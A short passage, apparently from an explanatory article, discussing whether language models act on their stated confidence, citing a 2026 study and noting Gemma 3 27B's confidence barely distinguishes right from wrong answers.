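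*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the opposite combination in the models it tested, which often stated their uncertainty accurately but kept answering when a wrong answer carried a severe penalty, so their scores collapsed. Someone can still use such a model's stated confidence by applying the threshold outside the model, provided that they have checked the confidence against outcomes. With a model like Gemma 3 27B, the same threshold would pass many wrong answers, because its stated confidence differs little between right and wrong answers.
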